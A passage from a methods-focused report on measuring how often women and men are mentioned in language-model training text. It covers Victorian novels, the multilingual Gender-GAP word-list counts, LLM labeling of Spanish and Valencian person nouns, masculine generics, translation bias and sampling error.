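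Women get about as much space in Victorian novels as in recent ones, so older fiction doesn't necessarily have a wider gap between women and men. A cutoff of 1931 excludes the recovery after 1970, but also the low point of the 1950s and 1960s.

Victorian novels describe women and men more differently than recent novels do. Underwood and colleagues trained software to guess a character's gender from about 54 words of description, after removing obvious clues such as "husband". It was right about 76% of the time for characters in books from the mid-nineteenth century and 66% for those from the early twenty-first. Adding Victorian novels to a corpus could therefore narrow the gap between mentions of women and men but increase stereotyping.

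Most library books aren't novels, though. The Harvard collection also covers law, philosophy and science, and women wrote a far smaller share of nonfiction in the nineteenth century than later. The men who wrote these books probably wrote mostly about other men, and they often used "he" for people in general. Applying a ratio from fiction to the whole collection would be a mistake.

Direct counts would settle this, but they are hard to find for the new public-domain sets. Cargnelutti and colleagues analyzed dates, languages, topics and scanning quality, but not gender. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a cleaned version of the same volumes, released in August 2026. It contains 217 billion tokens, already divided into 7 billion sentences, so repeating Tan and Celis's count on its English volumes should be fairly simple.

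Some models are already trained almost entirely on such text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, 97.7% of them from the Harvard books. The model's pretraining corpus therefore has almost the same gender balance as the Harvard books.

### Errors particular to books

A first-person narrator is the most important character that a count can miss, because "I" has no gender. Underwood and colleagues left such narrators out. A pronoun count includes them only when somebody else refers to them as "he" or "she". Electrostani's ratio of 2.0:1 for *The Great Gatsby* therefore leaves out most references to the male narrator, Nick Carraway, and a pronoun count of *Jane Eyre* would miss most references to its heroine. Whether this error understates the share of women or men in a whole collection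 depends on how many of the narrators are women.

Titles such as "Mr." and "Mrs." can cause errors when software merges similar names. The formula that Nagaraj and Kejriwal used gives "Mr. Bennet" and "Mrs. Bennet" a similarity of 0.95, so the software can count a husband and wife as one person. "Miss Bennet" and "Mr. Bennet" score 0.76, which is also above the threshold for merging. "Lizzy" and "Elizabeth" are the same woman in *Pride and Prejudice*, but they score only 0.29 and would count as two people.

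A title such as "Mrs." can also be the best evidence of gender, and BookNLP uses it. A tool that relies only on first names can't tell the gender of "Mrs. Bennet", and it may count "Mrs. John Dashwood", an older style that gives a wife her husband's name, as a man. But titles don't always identify a person. Underwood and colleagues point out that "Miss Bennet" can refer to different women in one novel. They also note that a search for names misses anyone the book calls only "the footman". It also misses characters called only "the maid" or "his wife".

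BookNLP's published error rates make it possible to estimate how much its mistakes matter. When it labels a character female, it is right 94.7% of the time, and it finds 83.1% of the women. For men the figures are 91.3% and 85.7%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the number of characters it reports for every 100 who exist:

- women: 83.1 ÷ 0.947 ≈ 88
- men: 85.7 ÷ 0.913 ≈ 94

A set of characters with equal numbers of women and men would therefore appear to have about 1.07 men for every woman. This bias is far too small to explain the gaps in fiction.

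Pronoun counts avoid most problems with names, but they include pronouns that refer to animals. Electrostani suggests that male animals largely account for the 18:1 ratio of male to female pronouns in Jack London's *The Call of the Wild*, whose hero is a dog. A measure of how often a collection of children's books mentions people should count animals separately.

Scanning books also introduces errors. Luo and colleagues had to rejoin words that the scanning software had split, and a split that turns "she" into "s he" replaces a female pronoun with a male one. Books printed before about 1800 often have a long "s" that looks like an "f", so software may read "she" as "fhe", and a search for "she" will miss it. This doesn't affect male pronouns, because "he" and "him" have no "s" and printers used the ordinary "s" at the end of words like "his". Searching for "fhe" and "s he" in a sample of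 the scans would show whether the count needs correcting.

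## Measuring many languages with translated word lists

Researchers can compare many languages by translating one list of gendered words and counting the matches in each language's text. The largest such comparison covers 55 languages and reports that male nouns are more common than female ones on average. But in web text, female nouns are more common in about as many languages as male nouns are. Some of the widest gaps between male and female counts probably come from words with a second meaning.

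### How the Gender-GAP pipeline works

Muller and colleagues, who work at Meta, built Gender-GAP to produce comparable counts with simple software. It has four steps:

1. They started with about 30 English nouns for people and relatives. These come from a list that Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, wrote for testing language models. It has ten nouns for women (such as "lady" and "wife"), eleven for men (such as "guy" and "grandpa") and nine that leave gender open (such as "person" and "spouse").
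2. Native speakers translated the singular and plural of each noun. They could give several translations, including formal and informal words and different case endings. They also changed a word's class where necessary. Spanish *abuelos* is on both the masculine and the unspecified list, because it can mean "grandfathers" or "grandparents".
3. Software split each text into words, with special tools for languages such as Thai that don't put spaces between them.
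4. The software counted the matches for each class and divided them by the total number of words.

The sentence "My mother was a nurse" has one female match, "mother", in five words, so its female share is 20%. "Nurse" doesn't count as a match because it isn't on any of the lists.

Muller and colleagues warn against comparing these shares across languages. Finnish often uses one word where English uses several, so the same content produces a higher share in Finnish. The male-to-female ratio avoids this problem, but it still depends on how well the list fits the language.

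### Results for web pages, news and Wikipedia text

They ran the pipeline on three kinds of text. FLORES contains sentences based on Wikipedia, and NTREX contains 1,997 sentences from news stories. Translators produced both from English originals, so each set has the same content in every language. The third set is a sample of raw Common Crawl text with 100,000 documents per language. The English documents average only about 25 words, so they are probably short passages, not whole web pages.

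| Text | Male nouns (share of all words) | Female nouns (share of all words) | Male-to-female ratio (nouns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 0.144% | 0.128% | 1.13:1 |
| NTREX | 0.224% | 0.180% | 1.24:1 |
| Common Crawl | 0.260% | 0.212% | 1.23:1 |

These are the published averages across languages, and the one for Common Crawl is doubtful. The detailed table has 48 languages, half with more male nouns and half with more female ones. Averaging its rows gives 0.219% male and 0.216% female, or 1.01:1. The published average may include languages missing from that table, such as Vietnamese and Urdu, which have far more male nouns than female ones in other text.

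Languages with many matches also have a large effect on the average. Leaving out Mongolian alone would change the ratio for the 48 languages to 0.95:1. Persian has the highest shares, at more than 1.4% for each gender, roughly ten times its shares in FLORES. Spam pages of repeated keywords, which developers usually remove, could explain such figures.

Muller and colleagues found that 30 of 45 languages lean masculine on NTREX. They counted a gap only if it was more than twice its standard error, which measures how much a result is likely to vary by chance. But the 30 include Arabic, which has about 55 male nouns and 54 female ones in 51,388 words. The table seems to give the gaps as percentages and the standard errors as proportions, which makes the errors appear 100 times too small. With the units corrected, about 18 of the 30 languages still meet the threshold, including Spanish and Italian.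 English, with about 98 male nouns and 80 female ones, does not.

Muller and colleagues also report that 16 of 54 languages lean masculine in all three sets. Only 45 of the languages have NTREX results, so 16 of 45 would be fairer. The 16 include Spanish, French, Catalan, Italian, Belarusian and Indonesian. They suggest that these languages have an inherent gender bias, but a poorly fitting word list would give the same result in all three sets.

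The next table shows the male-to-female ratio of nouns in ten languages.

| Language | FLORES (Wikipedia) | NTREX (news) | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 2.70:1 | 2.56:1 | 3.66:1 |
| Spanish | 1.93:1 | 1.83:1 | 2.09:1 |
| Swedish | 1.48:1 | 1.70:1 | 2.08:1 |
| English | 0.54:1 | 1.22:1 | 0.96:1 |
| Tamil | 0.60:1 | 0.89:1 | 0.88:1 |
| Lithuanian | 0.63:1 | 1.16:1 | 0.79:1 |
| German | 0.52:1 | 1.19:1 | 0.69:1 |
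| Mandarin Chinese | 0.42:1 | 0.77:1 | 0.57:1 |
| Danish | 0.35:1 | 0.96:1 | 0.56:1 |
| Thai | 0.24:1 | 0.31:1 | 0.15:1 |

English, Lithuanian and German lean male in the news and female in the other two sets. Of the ten languages, all but Belarusian and Spanish have a higher ratio in NTREX than in FLORES. Each set has the same content in every language, so the ten results amount to one comparison between two small English sources. The English FLORES ratio comes from about 15 male nouns and 28 female ones.

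### How one ambiguous word changes a ratio

The Spanish web sample has 3,046,193 words, of which 0.255% are male nouns and 0.122% female ones. That is about 7,768 male and 3,716 female matches:

7,768 ÷ 3,716 ≈ 2.09

Spanish *padres* can mean "fathers" or "parents". If it accounted for 1,500 of the male matches (the real number is unpublished), keeping it only on the unspecified list would leave 6,268 male matches and lower the ratio to 1.69:1. Counting half of those 1,500 matches as male would give 1.89:1. *Hijos* (sons or children) and *hermanos* (brothers or siblings) raise the same problem. The gap would disappear only if about 52% of all the male matches were neutral.

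Some ambiguous words have meanings that don't refer to people. In Vietnamese, *ba* means both "father" and "three", so when a news sentence said a pharmacy chain was sold "three years ago", the software counted a mention of a father. Swedish *man* can mean "man" or the impersonal "one", as in "one never knows". Danish spells these differently (*mand* and *man*), which probably explains much of the difference between the results for these two closely related languages.

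FLORES makes such errors easier to find because its sentences have the same content in every language. The table converts the published shares into numbers of nouns.

| Language | Male nouns | Female nouns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15 | 28 |
| Danish | 10 | 29 |
| Swedish | 37 | 25 |
| Spanish | 54 | 28 |
| Vietnamese | 76 | 35 |
| Mongolian | 191 | 60 |
| Maltese | 45 | 166 |
| Zulu | 11 | 73 |

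In translations of the same sentences, Spanish has exactly as many listed female nouns as English but more than three times as many male ones. The sentences mention the same people, so the extra male nouns must come from the translation or the word list. The Maltese sentences have 166 female nouns and the English ones only 28, most likely because a listed Maltese word has another common meaning. The Maltese web ratio of 0.32:1 is therefore poor evidence about Maltese web pages. Anyone using a translated list can first compare counts this way and look up the words responsible for any surprising total.

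Languages with many word forms are also prone to missed matches. Estonian adds endings to nouns, so *naine* (a woman) becomes *naisele* (to a woman). Including these forms made the Estonian list about seven times as long as the average. Zulu combines so many elements into one word that the software may not recognize a listed noun inside it. If a list includes more forms of "woman" than of "man", the missed matches will skew the ratio as well as lower the totals.

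Some languages have no neutral word for a concept. In Lithuanian, "siblings" is *broliai ir seserys*, "brothers and sisters", which adds one noun to each side of the ratio and brings it closer to 1:1. Catalan has the opposite problem, because ten words can translate "kid". One of them, *jove*, is also the ordinary adjective for "young".

### What family words leave out

Seven of the ten female nouns and seven of the eleven male nouns on the English list are family words, and none of the 21 is a job title. A news story about a female minister that mentions her husband could therefore add one to the male count and nothing to the female count. Muller and colleagues suggest adding occupations and pronouns in future work.

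Most text also contains none of the listed nouns. In Common Crawl, an average of 12% of documents have at least one match, ranging from 2.4% in Korean to 32.1% in Mongolian. These percentages include neutral nouns like "person", so even fewer documents contribute to the ratio. High percentages can also include false matches. Vietnamese has the highest percentage in any of the sets, 45.7% on NTREX, partly because its word for "three" matches a listed noun.

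Other measures can point in the opposite direction. Dutch, German and Hindi all have more female than male nouns in the Common Crawl samples, but studies that count pronouns or people in other texts find a male majority:

- *Transforming Dutch* (2024) reports that 79.1% of third-person pronouns are masculine in SoNaR-1, a collection of 861 documents of various kinds. Dutch speakers can also use *hij* ("he") for things, so the figure may not refer only to people.
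- *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) counted people mentioned by name in 10,019 German newspaper texts from 2023, and 61.5% of the mentions were of men.
- *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to label about 10,700 references in Hindi Wikipedia text, nearly all of them to humans. It labeled 72.2% male and 27.4% female.

| Language | Nouns in Common Crawl | Other measure |
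|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.80:1 | 3.8:1 (pronouns, mixed documents) |
| German | 0.69:1 | 1.6:1 (named mentions, newspapers) |
| Hindi | 0.70:1 | 2.6:1 (references, Wikipedia) |

These comparisons use different texts as well as different units, so they can't show how much of the reversal comes from the choice of words to count. But they fit the pattern in English, where nouns on the web are nearly balanced and pronouns are mostly male. A language that leans female in Gender-GAP may still have a corpus that is mainly about men.

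### A longer list with more languages to check

In *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?* (2024), Yu, Kim and colleagues translated a broader English list into eight languages. They used three machine translation services and asked three native speakers of each language to check the translations. If most reviewers found a translation neutral or unnatural, the researchers removed it together with its counterpart for the other gender.

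They then tested the lists on TED talks translated into many languages. For English sentences that contained a gendered word, they calculated how often the translated list also found one in the translated sentence. They counted male and female sentences only in English and the four languages with the best results.

| Language | Gendered English sentences also found in translation | Male-to-female ratio (sentences) |
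|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.69:1 |
| German | 91.7% | 0.96:1 |
| Spanish | 81.5% | 1.97:1 |
| Portuguese | 76.9% | 1.93:1 |
| Chinese | 75.2% | 1.75:1 |
| Indonesian | 46.5% | – |
| Russian | 45.2% | – |
| Japanese | 36.6% | – |
| Arabic | 19.0% | – |

Yu and colleagues give different reasons for the low figures. Indonesian often uses a neutral word where English uses a gendered one, and Japanese speakers tend to leave out "he" and "she" when the meaning is clear, so text in these languages may contain few gendered words for the list to find. Russian and Arabic nouns have many forms, so the list misses gendered words that are in the text. A researcher can't tell from a low percentage alone whether gendered words are rare or the list missed them.

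The test also can't detect false matches. The Spanish list matched 114,168 sentences as gendered in the whole collection, compared with 34,970 for the English list. Missing translations probably don't explain the difference, because the test had similar numbers of translated sentences in the two languages. Some Spanish words on the list probably have uses that don't indicate a person's gender.

German is the only one of the five languages with more female than male sentences. Yu and colleagues removed *sie* because it can mean "she" or a polite "you", and their rule would also have removed *er* ("he"). The German count would then rely more on nouns, which could explain why it is nearly balanced, but this is hard to reconcile with the list's high success rate.

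For Spanish, Derner and colleagues reject translated lists altogether and use a language model to find nouns and pronouns that refer to people.

### African languages

Gender-GAP reports a male-to-female ratio of 0.88:1 for Swahili in Common Crawl. For Zulu and Ganda it reports only FLORES results, and the Ganda ratio is based on about five male nouns and 18 female ones. Later counts for African languages are hard to find.

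In *Examining the Cultural Encoding of Gender Bias in LLMs*, Oppong et al. (2025) tested models in Amharic, which has grammatical gender, and Twi, which does not. The tests cover translation, image generation and sentence completion, so they measure the models' output rather than the contents of the corpora.

Many languages also have less text to count. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), African languages make up less than 0.5% of the more than 4 billion documents in FineWeb2, a web collection that excludes English, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%. In a very small corpus, one large source, such as a Bible translation or a news site, can determine the ratio, so a count should report the main sources as well as the total.

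### What translated text does to the balance

Much of the text in smaller languages may be translation. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined 6.38 billion web sentences that had a match in at least one other language and found that 57.1% had matches in at least two others. Sentences in the ten languages with the least data appeared in an average of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Text that appears in so many languages was most likely machine-translated.

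It can add male references that were not in the original. English "the teacher" leaves gender open, but a Spanish translation usually has to choose between *el profesor* and *la profesora*. Studies of several systems have found that they mostly choose the masculine:

- In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), two models, Llama 2 and TowerBase, chose masculine forms about 85% of the time when the source gave no clue. A related model trained to follow instructions, TowerInstruct, chose feminine forms about 25% of the time.
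- *Building Bridges* (2024) found 93–96% masculine forms in translations into German. For plural nouns in context, two systems produced 85% masculine forms and about 15% neutral ones.
- *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found that systems translating from Basque often used masculine forms even for housekeepers and receptionists, jobs held mainly by women.

Suppose a Spanish corpus has 200,000 masculine and 100,000 feminine nouns for people. Its developers add translated pages with another 100,000 such nouns, none of which had a specified gender in the source text. If 85% of the added nouns are masculine, the ratio of masculine to feminine nouns rises from 2:1 to 2.48:1, even though the source text didn't identify any of these people as men.

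Human translators also add masculine forms. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) reports that translations of European Parliament debates contain many masculine generics for mixed groups or people of unknown gender. In NTREX, the English news sentences have about 98 male and 80 female nouns, and the Spanish versions have 156 male and 85 female. In one sentence, a "13-year-old" injured by a shark became *un niño* (a boy) in Spanish.

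Translated talks also show a male majority. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined words that describe the speaker, such as the adjective in "I was tired", in Spanish, French and Italian translations of TED talks. These words were clearly skewed toward masculine forms. The translators did not necessarily cause the skew, because if most of the speakers were men, many of these translations were correct.

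Gender-GAP would miss most of the effect of translation on a web corpus. Its Spanish list doesn't include *profesor*, so translating the neutral "teacher" as the masculine *profesor* would not change the count, but translating "a child" as *un niño* would add a male noun. A better test would count all nouns for people separately in original and translated Spanish pages, and list masculine generics separately.

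## Measuring languages in which every noun has a gender

In Spanish and similar languages, most nouns for people are masculine or feminine, so researchers can count many more gendered references than in English. Masculine references outnumber feminine ones by about 4:1 to 6:1 in samples of Spanish text and 2:1 to 3:1 in official documents in Valencian (the variety of Catalan spoken in the Valencia region). But some of the masculine words refer to mixed groups, so the ratio of men to women mentioned is probably lower.

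### Why a word list fails

A short list of pronouns and common nouns misses most of the gendered words in Spanish, such as the job titles *enfermero* and *enfermera* (male and female nurse). Counting pronouns is also less useful, because speakers usually leave out *él* ("he") and *ella* ("she") when the subject is clear, and *su* can mean "his" or "her".

Counting every masculine and feminine word doesn't show how often women and men are mentioned, because most nouns refer to things. In a sample of 1,000 Spanish sentences from the European Parliament, Derner and colleagues found 3,531 masculine nouns and pronouns and 3,131 feminine ones, a ratio of 1.13:1. Among the words that referred to people, the ratio was 3.98:1. The overall ratio was much lower because the remaining words were almost equally divided (2,990 masculine and 2,995 feminine).

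A dictionary of nouns for people avoids some of this, but many of these nouns have a second meaning. In French, *facteur* can mean "mail carrier" or "factor", and *navigateur* can mean "sailor" or "web browser". Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, collected 16,652 French nouns for people and needed a language model to check the matches in context.

### Labeling each noun with a language model

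Derner and colleagues use a language model to process a text one sentence at a time, in three steps:

1. Find every noun and pronoun.
2. Decide whether each one refers to a person.
3. Label its grammatical gender as masculine or feminine.

A single prompt covers all three steps and includes five example sentences that the researchers labeled themselves. They leave out surnames and adjectives, since an adjective's gender usually follows that of a noun.

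Their own illustration is *La enfermera va al hospital* ("The nurse goes to the hospital").

| Word | Refers to a person? | Grammatical gender | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *enfermera* | Yes | Feminine | Adds one feminine word |
| *hospital* | No | Masculine | None |

Counting all nouns in this example would give one masculine and one feminine noun, while a Spanish version of the BOLD list would match no words. After labeling every sentence, the researchers divide the number of masculine words for people by the number of feminine ones.

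This is a count of words, so one person can add several. One of the five examples contains "Mi colega Sr. Allan Hofmann" ("my colleague Mr. Allan Hofmann"), with *colega*, *Sr.* and *Allan* each labeled as masculine. A text that gives titles and first names more often for men than for women will have a higher ratio, even if it mentions as many women as men.

The examples also contain 14 masculine words for people and two feminine ones. This could push the model toward "masculine" in doubtful cases, such as *periodista* ("journalist"), which has the same form for women and men. Repeating a count with the genders in the examples reversed would show whether the imbalance affects the result.

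### How accurate the labels are

To test the method, Derner and colleagues labeled 100 Spanish sentences by hand and ran five language models on them, five times each. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F-score, 90.24%, while the two open models scored 77.58% and 80.68%. On 100 hand-labeled Valencian sentences, GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.43%. All five models date from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

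The F-score combines precision, which falls when the model returns wrong or extra words, and recall, which falls when it misses words. A word counts as correct only if both of its labels are right.

precision = correct words ÷ all words returned

recall = correct words ÷ (correct words + missed words)

F-score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For Spanish, precision was 89.53% and recall 90.96%, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.8953 × 0.9096 ÷ 1.8049 ≈ 0.902. Recall here excludes words that the model found but mislabeled. Under the usual definition, those words also count as failures, which would lower the scores to about 89.5% for Spanish and 82.8% for Valencian.

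The published percentages also make it possible to estimate how common each kind of error was.

| For every 100 hand-labeled words | Spanish | Valencian |
|---|---|---|
| Found and labeled correctly | 89 | 81 |
| Found but mislabeled | 2 | 4 |
| Missed | 9 | 15 |
| Extra words returned | 9 | 11 |

Only about one noun or pronoun in ten in the parliamentary text refers to a person. If the two mislabeled words in every 100 were all words for people, about a fifth of the words for people would be mislabeled. A separate score for these words would be more informative than the overall F-score.

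The Spanish test sentences and the examples in the prompt both came from the European Parliament, so accuracy on web pages or news could well be lower.

### Results for Spanish and Valencian

Derner and colleagues measured four collections of Spanish text that have English versions. These include CCAligned (web pages from Common Crawl), Global Voices (a site for news and stories from around the world), and WMT-News (news text for translation research). The researchers took two random samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each collection and counted the BOLD words in the English versions.

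| Sample | English: male and female words | English ratio | Spanish: masculine and feminine words | Spanish ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament 1 | 32 and 23 | 1.39:1 | 541 and 136 | 3.98:1 |
| European Parliament 2 | 38 and 26 | 1.46:1 | 587 and 149 | 3.94:1 |
| CCAligned 1 | 16 and 15 | 1.07:1 | 246 and 61 | 4.03:1 |
| CCAligned 2 | 15 and 14 | 1.07:1 | 254 and 56 | 4.54:1 |
| Global Voices 1 | 136 and 95 | 1.43:1 | 869 and 194 | 4.48:1 |
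| Global Voices 2 | 129 and 90 | 1.43:1 | 830 and 189 | 4.39:1 |
| WMT-News 1 | 200 and 65 | 3.08:1 | 797 and 132 | 6.04:1 |
| WMT-News 2 | 248 and 72 | 3.44:1 | 840 and 161 | 5.22:1 |

The Spanish ratio is higher in every sample, even though the English and Spanish versions describe the same people. But the two methods count different things, so Derner and colleagues present the English figures only as background. "The doctor" adds nothing to the English count, while *el médico* adds a masculine word to the Spanish one. In the first CCAligned sample, the English ratio comes from 31 words and the Spanish ratio from 307. The higher Spanish ratios therefore can't show that the Spanish versions are more male-dominated than the English ones.

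A better comparison is with the other count of Spanish web text, where Muller and colleagues' translated list gave a ratio of 2.09:1, about half that in the CCAligned samples. The two counts used different pages, but much of the difference is probably due to the list's lack of job titles.

The Valencian texts are official documents that had already been used to train a language model called Aitana-6.3B.

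| Valencian texts | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the University of Alicante | 2.21:1 | 2.88:1 |
| Regional government documents | 2.72:1 | 2.41:1 |
| Regional parliament and its committees | 2.38:1 | 2.03:1 |

Derner and colleagues suggest that official documents may use more inclusive wording. This is plausible, so the lower ratios may reflect the type of document more than Valencian in general.

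### Do masculine generics inflate the ratio?

The main objection to these figures is that the method counts every masculine generic as male. *Los profesores*, for example, adds to the male count even if half of the teachers are women.

Derner and colleagues reply that this convention itself contributes to the under-representation of women. They also say that naming both genders, as in *profesores y profesoras*, has become the standard, and cite guidelines from UN Women. That standard is contested. According to *Is There a Woman in Los Candidatos?* (2025), the Real Academia Española, which publishes the best-known dictionary and grammar of Spanish, is among those who maintain that people readily understand masculine forms as generic.

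The reply justifies counting masculine generics, but not treating them as references to men. A study of which word forms a model will learn should include them, while a study of how often a corpus refers to men should count them separately.

Suppose a corpus has 400 masculine and 100 feminine words for people, a ratio of 4:1. If 150 of the masculine words are generic, leaving them out gives 250:100, or 2.5:1. Dividing them equally between women and men gives 325:175, or 1.9:1.

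The best evidence on how common generics are in real text comes from German. In *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues, 2024), two students labeled 261 press texts by hand, 184 from the news agency DPA and the rest from three magazines.

| Kind of person noun | Share of person nouns |
|---|---|
| Words of fixed gender, such as *die Person* | 27.3% |
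| Masculine generics | 25.0% |
| Masculine words for specific men | 22.9% |
| Words that include gender in their meaning, such as *Frau* ("woman") and *Onkel* ("uncle") | 10.0% |
| Feminine forms, such as *Lehrerin* ("female teacher") | 8.0% |

Masculine forms outnumber feminine ones by about 6:1 when generics are counted and by 2.9:1 when they are not. Neither figure includes words like *Frau* ("woman") and *Onkel* ("uncle"), because the published results don't divide them by gender. Even if all of those words referred to women, words for specific men would still outnumber words for specific women.

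The students agreed on only 78% of the words that at least one of them had marked as referring to a person, and the results use only the words they agreed on. Many of the disagreements were about articles and adjectives, which don't affect these ratios.

The counts for the eight Spanish samples total 4,964 masculine and 1,078 feminine words, a ratio of 4.6:1. If half of the masculine words were generic, roughly the proportion in the German texts, removing them would lower the ratio to 2.3:1. The true generic share is probably smaller, because the Spanish count also includes first names, titles and pronouns, which are less often generic. The male majority would disappear only if 78% of the masculine words were generic.

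In the German study, the shares of men and women also varied widely by source. Among words for people whose gender was clear from context, 80% in the news agency's texts referred to men and 19% to women. In the magazines, 45% referred to men and 53% to women, largely because one of the three is the women's magazine *Brigitte*.

Doyen and Todirascu examined two sets of French answers that people had written to general questions, after using software to remove exchanges about particular people. Masculine generics made up 61% of the nouns for people in one set and 65% in the other, while neutral nouns such as *personne* made up 15% and 19%. Forms that name both genders, such as *il ou elle* ("he or she"), appeared less than once per 100 nouns for people. The masculine shares are much higher than the German 25%, partly because of the filtering. They suggest that the masculine was still the usual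 choice for people in general, at least in these French texts.

Generics are hard to separate from other masculine words because they look the same. In German, *drei Wissenschaftler und eine Wissenschaftlerin* means "three male scientists and one female scientist", but *die Wissenschaftler* in a sentence about scientists in general may include women. Researchers can't sort whole documents either, because 44% of the German texts contained both uses. One text called Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman, a woman and a man, *die Psychologen*. In 2024, Müller-Spitzer and colleagues wrote that software could not yet reliably distinguish the two uses. Current language models may be able to, and the published German labels would be a good way to test them.

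Another option is to count only words that describe one known person, such as those TED speakers use about themselves. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* found a male majority in translations of those words, which generic plurals can't explain.

### How readers understand masculine generics

Experiments suggest that readers don't take masculine generics to include women and men equally, which is some reason to count these generics as male.

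Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, repeated a German experiment from 2001 with twelve research groups. They asked participants to name three politicians, three singers, three athletes and three television hosts. On average, participants named 2.47 women out of a possible 12 when the question used the generic masculine and 3.6 when it used both forms, as in "female and male politicians". With a capital I inside the word, as in *PolitikerInnen*, they named 5.52. That spelling looks much like the feminine plural, so some participants may have thought the question was mainly about women.

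The wording explains only part of the male majority in the answers. In a larger comparison of 2,697 people and six categories, those who saw a neutral wording named about 19% more women than those who saw the generic masculine, but they still named mostly men.

For the Spanish experiment in *Is There a Woman in Los Candidatos?*, 837 people read a profile of job candidates and then chose one of four pictures, two of women and two of men. When the profile used masculine forms, about 27% of men and 42% of women chose a picture of a woman. When it used one of three alternatives (paired forms, neutral nouns or the new ending *-e*), 47–64% of men and 60–67% of women did.

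Earlier Spanish studies had more mixed results. In one, masculine forms worked as generics less than half the time, but a similar survey ten years later found a much weaker male bias. Participants in both surveys took the questions home, so they had time to think about their answers. German results are more consistent. *A Systematic Review of the Effects of Gender-Fair Language in German*, which covers 38 studies, concludes that alternatives to the generic masculine make readers think of women more.

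In these experiments, masculine generics bring men to mind more than the alternatives do, but many readers still think of women. Counting each masculine generic as a full reference to a man therefore overstates the gap between mentions of men and women, while treating them all as neutral probably understates it. The experiments tested people, and a language model could learn something different from the same words.

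### Words of fixed gender

Some nouns keep the same grammatical gender whoever they refer to, such as the feminine *la persona* ("the person") and *la víctima* ("the victim") and the masculine *el individuo* ("the individual"). Derner and colleagues count these words by their grammatical gender and report that they make up 5.8% of the Spanish words for people.

These words are a small share of the total, but they affect the ratio because they are unevenly divided. The method counted 258 of them as feminine, 149 of which were *personas*, and 92 as masculine. They make up 24% of all the feminine words but only 2% of the masculine ones, so leaving them out raises the combined Spanish ratio from 4.6:1 to 5.9:1.

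If the same proportions hold in the invented corpus of 400 masculine and 100 feminine words, this correction shifts the result in the opposite direction from the correction for generics.

| Words counted | Masculine | Feminine | Male-to-female ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words for people | 400 | 100 | 4:1 |
| Without masculine generics | 250 | 100 | 2.5:1 |
| Without words of fixed gender | 393 | 76 | 5.2:1 |
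| Without either | 243 | 76 | 3.2:1 |

Anyone who removes masculine generics should also remove words like *persona*, because removing only the generics makes the corpus look more balanced than it is.

Readers may not treat these words as completely neutral either. In a French experiment described in *Neutral is not fair enough*, people asked to imagine someone in a given profession described more women when the instructions used the feminine *personne* than when they used the masculine *individu*. *Shifting social norms as a driving force for linguistic change* (2024) cites a similar finding for German words such as *die Person*. But a word's grammatical gender doesn't show whom the writer had in mind, so it is better to report these words separately.

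### How labeling errors change a ratio

Random labeling errors usually make a corpus look more balanced than it is, because the larger group has more words to mislabel. Suppose a corpus has 400 masculine words and 100 feminine ones, and a model gives the wrong gender to 5% of each. The model labels 20 masculine words as feminine and 5 feminine words as masculine, so the measured ratio is 385:115, or 3.3:1, instead of 4:1.

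If the error rate is known and is the same in both directions, a researcher can correct the count:

true masculine words = (masculine words counted − error rate × total) ÷ (1 − 2 × error rate)

Here that gives (385 − 0.05 × 500) ÷ 0.9 = 400. If the errors go mostly in one direction, the correction needs a separate rate for each gender. A model that labeled 5% of the feminine words as masculine and made no other errors would raise the ratio to 405:95, or 4.3:1.

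Mistaking things for people can have a larger effect, because words for things are much more common. The first European Parliament sample has about 6,000 words for things, evenly divided between masculine and feminine. If the model had mistaken just 1% of these for words for people, about 30 of the 541 masculine words and 30 of the 136 feminine words counted as people would be errors. Without them, the ratio of masculine to feminine words would be 511:106, or 4.8:1, instead of 3.98:1.

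Missed words do not change the ratio if the model misses the same proportion of each gender. Checking by hand a few hundred feminine and masculine words for people would show whether it does and provide the error rates for the correction.

### How much samples differ

The ratio in a sample of 1,000 sentences can differ noticeably from the ratio in the whole collection. Derner and colleagues took two samples from each source, which gives some idea of how much the ratio varies. The two European Parliament samples are almost identical (3.98:1 and 3.94:1), but the news samples are 6.04:1 and 5.22:1, and those from the University of Alicante are 2.21:1 and 2.88:1.

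A rough 95% range for a ratio depends on the numbers of masculine words (M) and feminine words (F). It runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where:

k = e^(1.96 × √(1/M + 1/F))

| Sample | Words counted | Ratio | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned 1, English | 16 and 15 | 1.07:1 | 0.5:1 to 2.2:1 |
| CCAligned 1, Spanish | 246 and 61 | 4.03:1 | 3.0:1 to 5.3:1 |
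| WMT-News 1, Spanish | 797 and 132 | 6.04:1 | 5.0:1 to 7.3:1 |
| University of Alicante 1, Valencian | 472 and 214 | 2.21:1 | 1.9:1 to 2.6:1 |
| University of Alicante 2, Valencian | 504 and 175 | 2.88:1 | 2.4:1 to 3.4:1 |

The precision of a ratio depends mostly on the smaller of its two counts, so the number of feminine words is a better guide to precision than the number of sentences. The English CCAligned ratio is too uncertain to show whether the text mentions men or women more often. Both English samples gave 1.07:1, but each had only about 30 words, so the close agreement is mostly luck.

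Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula treats every word as independent. One sentence that lists the members of a committee can add a dozen words of the same gender, which may be why the two Alicante samples differ so much. A better method is to draw many new sets of whole sentences at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and see how much the ratio varies between sets. If the sample consists of whole documents, it is better to draw documents instead, since an article about one woman can contain dozens of feminine words.

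## Testing whether the gap reaches the model

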